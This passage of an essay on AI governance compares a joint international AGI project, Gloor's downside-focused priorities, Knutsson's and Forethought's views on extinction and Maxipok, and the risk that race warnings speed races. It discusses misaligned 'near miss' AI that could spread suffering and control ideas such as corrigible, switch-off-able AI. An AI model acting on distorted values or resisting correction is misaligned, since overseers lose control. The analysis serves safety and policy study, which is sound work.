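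Permanent terms would also have to replace the plan's interim ones within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But an intelligence explosion could change so much in five years that the leading member might by then be strong enough to dictate the new terms.

| Design | How it guards against tyranny | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limited mandate | Leaves little power for a dictator to capture | A great power defies the inspectors |
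| Expiry date | Lets later generations renegotiate | One side becomes dominant before the date |
| Divided control | Requires plotters in several countries | The host country seizes the buildings and models |
| Intelsat for AGI | Combines divided control with interim terms | The United States dominates, or China stays outside and races |

China could join MacAskill's project, and he would leave Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that more likely. But he assumes that the US government would not accept China as a founder, so the project might unite the democracies without ending the rivalry that makes the race most dangerous. It would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that its members could get far enough ahead to slow down later. If the Chinese government saw only the larger training runs, it might reasonably think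 the project was an arms race.

MacAskill tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option, but he worries that it would be bureaucratic and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He prefers democratic founders partly because he hopes they would allow more moral reflection and compromise than authoritarian governments would.

The draft treaty's definition of "beneficial" AI mentions individual rights and longer, happier human lives, but not animals or artificial minds. A founder that cared about them could ask the others to make it a major decision to use any workers that might suffer. Four of the nine founders could then block such use, even if the United States and the rest were in favour.

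## Choosing priorities when survival and suffering prevention conflict

Even if the founders of a joint AI project adopted such a rule, China joined, and the race ended, the people who had campaigned for the project would still disagree about what to do with it.

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor imagines two happy endings in which humanity abolishes suffering. In the first, it stays on Earth, and in the second, it spreads the same paradise across as many galaxies as possible. On many upside-focused views, the first ending is hardly a success compared with the second. On strongly downside-focused views, the first may be better, because settling space would prevent no further suffering on Earth and could go wrong. Gloor doubts that a small paradise could last for millions of years without technology that would make a large one just as easy to build.

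People with different values can agree more easily on how to fix a mostly happy future in which one problem makes 1 per cent of the population miserable. Nearly everyone would rather solve the problem and keep the happy lives than prevent the whole future to avoid the misery.

Those choices are distant, but survival and suffering prevention can conflict much sooner. Extra time for alignment research could make some of the worst outcomes more likely, and people who care about both goals have to divide their money and effort between the two.

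### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that produces a very bad outcome. An agreement that slows the race gives researchers more time to align AI with human values. If they only partly succeed, some systems that would otherwise have had unrelated goals will have distorted versions of human values instead. Gloor uses the term "aligned-ish AI" for the range of outcomes, from excellent to terrible, that alignment work makes more likely.

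Unlike an indifferent AI, one with values close to human ones may create minds for their own sake, so its mistakes could affect many more minds. If it tried to make as many happy minds as possible but misunderstood happiness, it could fill space with minds that felt nothing good, and some of them might suffer. Developers might also fix an AI's definition of suffering too early, which could leave out simple, insect-like digital minds that people would have come to care about after more thought.

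Some near misses come from the values of an AI's makers rather than from a technical failure. If the makers hate some group, the AI could faithfully adopt that hatred, and better alignment methods would only make it act on the hatred more reliably.

Gloor expects most near misses to cause no more suffering than an AI with random goals would, but he thinks a few could be exceptionally bad. An invented example shows why those few matter. An indifferent AI causes 1 unit of suffering and a good outcome causes none. Nine out of ten near misses also cause 1 unit, but the tenth causes 50. In the last row, researchers use some of the extra time an agreement gives them to make the worst kind of near miss five times rarer.

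| | Good outcome | Indifferent AI | Near miss | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.50 |
| Agreement | 75% | 19% | 6% | 0.54 |
| Agreement and work on the worst near misses | 75% | 19% | 6% | 0.31 |

The agreement makes a good outcome much more likely and halves the chance of an indifferent AI, but it also raises expected suffering by about 9 per cent. This is still a clear improvement on an upside-focused view, while on a downside-focused view the agreement is worth having only with the additional research.

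The result depends on how bad the worst near misses are. If they were less than about 38 times as bad as an indifferent AI, the agreement would reduce suffering without any extra research. Nobody knows the real figure. The example also leaves out the effect of an agreement on hostility. An agreement should make an AI's makers less likely to want it to hate anyone.

### Avoiding the worst failures first

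Gloor proposes "worst-case AI safety", which gives priority to the methods that best protect against the worst failures. One is to make AI systems corrigible, so that they let people correct them or switch them off. This leaves more time to notice a flaw before it becomes permanent. Another is to have a system do what a human overseer would approve of after thinking about the situation for a very long time.

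He also suggests that developers first build a limited AI that keeps the world stable and prevents arms races without trying to represent human values in full. This would avoid the risk of getting those values slightly wrong and give people more time to decide what to do next. He thinks an early, possibly flawed AI should not attempt a full account of human values, and notes that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the same point.

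A treaty could do part of this limited system's job by stabilising relations and preventing a race. The two would also complement each other. A corrigible AI obeys whoever controls it, including a cruel ruler, but political safeguards on who may give it orders could protect against that.

Gloor expects people with upside- and downside-focused views to favour much the same technical research, unless they believe they have very little time. In that case, upside-focused people might pursue the approach most likely to succeed, while downside-focused people might insist on the one whose failure would be least bad. Slowing the AI race would therefore also make it easier for the two groups to work together.

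### Choosing when one is unsure about values

Many people are unsure which moral view is right. Gloor suggests they first ask whether further reflection would be worth the time. If not, they have to choose projects while still uncertain.

Suppose the board of a foundation is 60 per cent confident in an upside-focused view and 40 per cent confident in a downside-focused one. It is considering three projects, each of which would do the following amount of good or harm on each view if it received the whole budget:

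| Project | Upside-focused view | Downside-focused view |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster shelters | 10 | −5 |
| Research on the worst near misses | 2 | 10 |
| Work towards an AI agreement | 8 | 7 |

The simplest method is to divide the money according to how likely the board thinks each view is to be correct. The shelters then get 60 per cent of the budget and the research 40 per cent. If benefits are proportional to spending, this split scores 6.8 on the upside-focused view and 1 on the other. Spending everything on the agreement scores 8 and 7 respectively, so it is better on both views, although it is not the top-scoring project on either.

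A moral parliament avoids this waste. The board imagines an assembly in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the board's credence in it, and the delegates bargain over the whole budget. In this case they would soon notice that both sides gain by funding the agreement. But nobody can observe an imaginary negotiation, so two people who use the method may reach different conclusions.

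Gloor also mentions variance voting, which MacAskill described in 2014. It rescales each view's scores to the same variance, then weights them by credence in that view. In this example, the agreement wins when credence in the upside-focused view is between about 21 and 76 per cent. But these cutoffs depend on which projects are compared, so adding a fourth could change them.

Another approach is to add up expected value across views without rescaling, which favours the view on which more is at stake. If all the upside-focused scores were a thousand times larger because they include the happiness of enormous future populations, the shelters would win even if the board were 99 per cent confident in the downside-focused view. Gloor gives this method some weight but prefers a parliament, because otherwise downside-focused views would have almost no influence.

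Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds that philosophers do not agree on how to compare value between moral theories, or even on whether such comparisons make sense. Some methods of comparison also give most weight to whichever theory makes the most extreme claims. Someone can always imagine a theory on which the best futures are a hundred times better still, and it is hard to justify being a hundred times less confident in that theory.

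### Gloor's portfolio

For a community that is completely unsure which kind of view is right, Gloor recommends a portfolio with many projects that are valuable under both, and few that harm one side unless they do much more good for the other. He includes work on AI strategy, AI safety research that addresses the worst failures, concern for non-human minds, and better decision-making in institutions.

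His list also includes international cooperation. Careful development without an arms race makes a misaligned AI less likely to spread suffering through space, and it gives people time to find the failures that matter most to each side.

A project can be good on both views and still not deserve funding. If work towards an agreement scored only 6 and 0, because governments were unlikely to listen, splitting the foundation's money between the shelters and the research would be better on both views. Gloor therefore leaves room for projects that only one side favours. Someone who leans towards an upside-focused view, or who finds an unusually cheap way to prevent a pandemic, could also make pandemic prevention a high priority.

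### Moral cooperation and extinction

Gloor considers moral cooperation an even stronger reason than uncertainty to support a mixed portfolio, because even people who have no doubts about their values have to live with others who disagree. He advises giving extra weight to projects that serve other people's values and less weight to projects that harm those values. The size of the adjustment depends on how many people hold those values and whether those people are potential allies.

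He draws on an idea he finds in both Kant and Parfit, that we should choose as if we were also choosing for everyone in a similar position. If people with downside-focused views undermined efforts to secure humanity's future whenever they could, they would have to expect the other side to undermine work against s-risks. Both groups do better if each avoids the measures the other finds most harmful.

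Gloor also proposes a shared rule under which everyone supports the views that people would probably reach after long reflection, weighted by how likely each view is. People could then spend less time arguing about ethics and would have no reason to seek an advantage for their own side at the other's expense. The rule requires a reasonably accurate idea of which views people would reach, which nobody has yet.

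Moral cooperation is especially important when it comes to extinction. Gloor holds that people with downside-focused views should not increase extinction risk, although some might infer from such views that extinction would be good because it would prevent space settlement. He thinks morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as concern for suffering, and most people want humanity to continue. Extinction would also kill everyone alive. And there are cooperative ways to reduce future suffering that other people can support.

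Even someone who cares only about the total amount of suffering, and who may not be moved by an appeal to respect, has practical reasons not to try to bring about extinction. Most catastrophes would leave survivors, who might rebuild a more violent civilisation. Any attempt would also turn governments and potential allies against work on s-risks, and would create the fear and hostility that make the worst futures more likely.

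*Beyond Existential Risk* shows how easily a calculation can make extinction seem better than survival. Suppose a pleasant civilisation in one solar system is already close to the best possible future, but there is no limit to how bad a future can be. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. On this theory, even a one in 10²² chance that someone will fill them all with suffering could outweigh everything good about survival. Forethought does not endorse the theory. When a probability that small seems to justify killing billions of people, the calculation is far more likely to be wrong than right.

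Many popular projects against extinction are neutral or harmful on downside-focused views, so Gloor thinks people who support them should also fund targeted work against s-risks to offset some of the expected harm.

### A stricter limit on preventing extinction

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, reaches a stricter conclusion by asking when it is acceptable to expose others to danger. It would be acceptable to drive faster than usual to get a severely injured person to hospital in time to prevent chronic pain, even though this slightly increases the risk to pedestrians. But it would be wrong to take the same risk only to make someone else's pleasure more intense.

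Knutsson thinks that creating huge happy populations resembles the second case. The victims of a terrible future could not have agreed to the risk, and they would probably not be the individuals who would have enjoyed a good future. Knutsson therefore concludes that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. This rule would exclude shelters if they made an s-risk more likely, whereas Gloor's portfolio could include them if their benefits were great enough.

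However, preventing extinction also saves people who are alive now, whose deaths Knutsson counts as disasters. A strict version of his rule would count against having children, since any child may suffer terribly and cannot consent beforehand. Most people think a good enough chance of a happy life justifies that risk. They could accept his concern about imposing suffering without treating it as an almost absolute limit.

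An AI agreement that also reduces hostility satisfies even Knutsson's rule, so this dispute has little bearing on whether to pursue one. It matters much more for projects that protect humanity without changing how people treat each other.

### Beyond existential risk

Forethought questions whether even people with upside-focused views should concentrate on survival. It challenges Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, which advises anyone pursuing the impartial good to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids an existential catastrophe.

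Let P be the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. If an action changes P to P′ and K to K′, the total improvement is

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

Forethought calls the first part the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. Maxipok takes account of only the first part.

Forethought gives an example in which following Maxipok leads to the wrong choice. Terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also make the world more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently reducing the value of civilisation by 5 per cent. If K starts at 1, the existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, although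 it makes the future worse by 0.04.

The same formula can show where the benefits of an AI agreement come from. Suppose an agreement raises P from 90 to 92 per cent and K from 0.10 to 0.11. The existential impact is 0.002 and the trajectory impact is 0.0092, so about four-fifths of the benefit comes from improving the future and the rest from making survival more likely.

Maxipok would be sound if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. Forethought considers three reasons to believe this and rejects each as too weak:

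- People may eventually discover what is truly good and do it. But a dictator might have no interest in doing so, as Moorhouse and MacAskill also argued.
- There may be a limit to how good a future can be, so that most decent futures come close to it. But there is no similar limit to how bad a future can be, so bad futures could still differ greatly.
- The best use of resources may be thousands of times better than any ordinary use. Forethought is undecided about this, but points out that different groups may divide up space. If only some of them chose the best use, the future could have any value in between.

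Another defence of Maxipok is that the effects of anything short of catastrophe will fade over millions of years. Forethought replies that advanced AI could enforce institutions indefinitely, and that the first groups to settle distant star systems might be able to defend those systems forever. It therefore recommends measures that people following Maxipok could overlook, such as treaties that expire unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

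The argument shows that concentrating only on existential risk can be a mistake, but it doesn't show that improving trajectories is easier. A foundation may have a clear idea of how to secure a dangerous laboratory but no idea how to make a civilisation 1 per cent better. Forethought still considers reducing existential risk important.

The formula also shows why people with downside-focused views can disagree with others about survival. If they expect the future to contain more bad than good, K is negative, and a higher chance of survival makes the total worse. A higher K improves the total whether K is positive or negative. Improving the future is therefore easier to agree on than survival, provided that people agree on what would make it better. Gloor similarly suggests that better futures may matter at least as much as survival even to people with upside-focused views.

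### Broad work for peace or targeted work on AI

A measure that serves both goals may not be the best choice for either. People who compare causes often ask how much good it would do to solve a problem (scale), how few people are already working on it (neglectedness), and how much progress extra effort would bring (tractability).

Tomasik preferred technical AI research partly because work for peace already has many supporters. But he thought some kinds of peace work were underfunded, and noted in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay that nuclear non-proliferation receives little money even compared with charities that fight poverty. Cooperation also seemed a good choice for donors who did not want to fund technical AI research, because it is a more mainstream cause.

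Neglectedness can matter a great deal. Suppose each doubling of a field's budget brings the same amount of progress. An extra million dollars then achieves about 700 times as much in a field that spends $1 million a year as in one that spends $1 billion. Work for peace, the larger field, would be the better choice only if each doubling of its budget did more than 700 times as much good.

The table below compares general work for peace with targeted work on AI agreements and on how AI systems bargain and make threats. Its entries are rough judgements.

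| Kind of work | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad work for peace | Very large, because it also prevents ordinary wars | Low overall, higher in parts such as non-proliferation | Low for a small group without access to governments |
| AI agreements | Large for both goals if major powers sign | Fairly high | Uncertain, because it depends on political will |
| AI bargaining and conflict | Large for s-risk, smaller for extinction | Very high | Moderate, because a few developers could adopt the results |

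Brauner and Grosse-Holz saw a similar tradeoff between neglected targeted projects and surer broad ones. They want a portfolio that includes work against specific extinction risks, work that only improves the future, and work such as global coordination that does both. They give the first kind a prominent place because we know of particular dangers this century and have reasonable ideas for reducing them. Improving people's values in the hope that later generations will keep them seems less urgent and harder.

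Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect work such as worst-case AI safety and efforts to widen moral concern to be more attractive to people with very strong downside-focused views. People who prioritise survival and people who prioritise preventing suffering therefore favour very different projects, but cooperation on AI can serve both goals.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, Tomasik considers it more useful to promote compromise over advanced AI, and to build the institutions that would make it possible, than to avert catastrophes in general. In July 2015, he added a note withdrawing his support for work against extinction risks other than AI. For some of these, such as malicious biotechnology, he thought the risk of complete extinction was not trivial compared with the risk of mere chaos and conflict. He advised people who care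 only about reducing suffering to choose more clearly beneficial projects, such as research on how to reduce suffering in the far future.

Knutsson surveys measures that other writers have proposed against s-risks, including international cooperation, rules for space, the prevention of AI arms races, safety mechanisms in AI systems, and ways to keep malevolent people out of power. He concentrates on moral improvement and on preventing the most dangerous conflicts. He suggests, among other things, helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences. This would relieve suffering now and might discourage future aggressors.

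That suggestion would do some good even if every theory about the far future is wrong. But stronger defences can prolong a war or alarm a nuclear-armed opponent, so they could either raise or lower s-risk. Knutsson's survey is more useful as a list of options than as a ranking, because it does not compare how much each measure would achieve for the same money.

Work on AI agreements looks like a good choice for a small group that cares about both goals, if it has some chance of influencing governments. A group that cares only about s-risk probably has better options in research on AI conflict and near misses. Individual skills could easily reverse these rankings. Gloor thinks talent, expertise and motivation can make up for a tenfold or even hundredfold difference in effectiveness, so an experienced diplomat may achieve more through ordinary diplomacy than through mediocre technical research.

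### Whether warnings about a race could speed it up

Arguing for cooperation by describing an AI arms race may help to start one. A friend of Tomasik's raised the worry with him that if governments took the idea seriously, they might begin racing earlier and leave less time for safety research.

Tomasik found some support for the worry in the philosopher David Chalmers's account of discussing advanced AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. The cadets and staff agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first, and knowing about the danger did not make them want to hold back.

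Tomasik nevertheless thought it was right to discuss arms races openly. Besides the fact that films had already spread the basic idea, he gave four reasons:

- Governments cannot design inspections or limits for a technology they do not understand.
- If they think about the problem decades ahead, they have time to negotiate and lose little by waiting, so they are less likely to panic.
- Analysts of other arms races seldom worry about discussing them in public, though he admitted that those who do worry may simply keep quiet.
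- A concrete danger is more persuasive than a general appeal for harmony.

Tomasik remained open to changing his mind, partly because of the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each release a piece of information, it becomes public as soon as one of them wrongly decides it is safe. If ten people decide independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of making this mistake, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will. People should therefore consult others before publishing something that might be dangerous. If public discussion of arms races proved harmful, Tomasik thought advocates could promote international cooperation for other reasons without mentioning AI.

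By 2026, nobody could keep the idea secret, because presidents and heads of companies were discussing the race in public. Tomasik's second reason is also much weaker now, because governments no longer have decades to negotiate with little sacrifice. But they still need to understand the technology to control it, so silence would now do more to prevent an agreement than a race.

A campaigner who exaggerates China's pursuit of superintelligence in the hope of frightening the US government into negotiating could just as easily persuade it to go faster. Advocates can reduce this risk by accurately describing what each side is known to be doing and explaining how a race could harm the winner as well as the loser.
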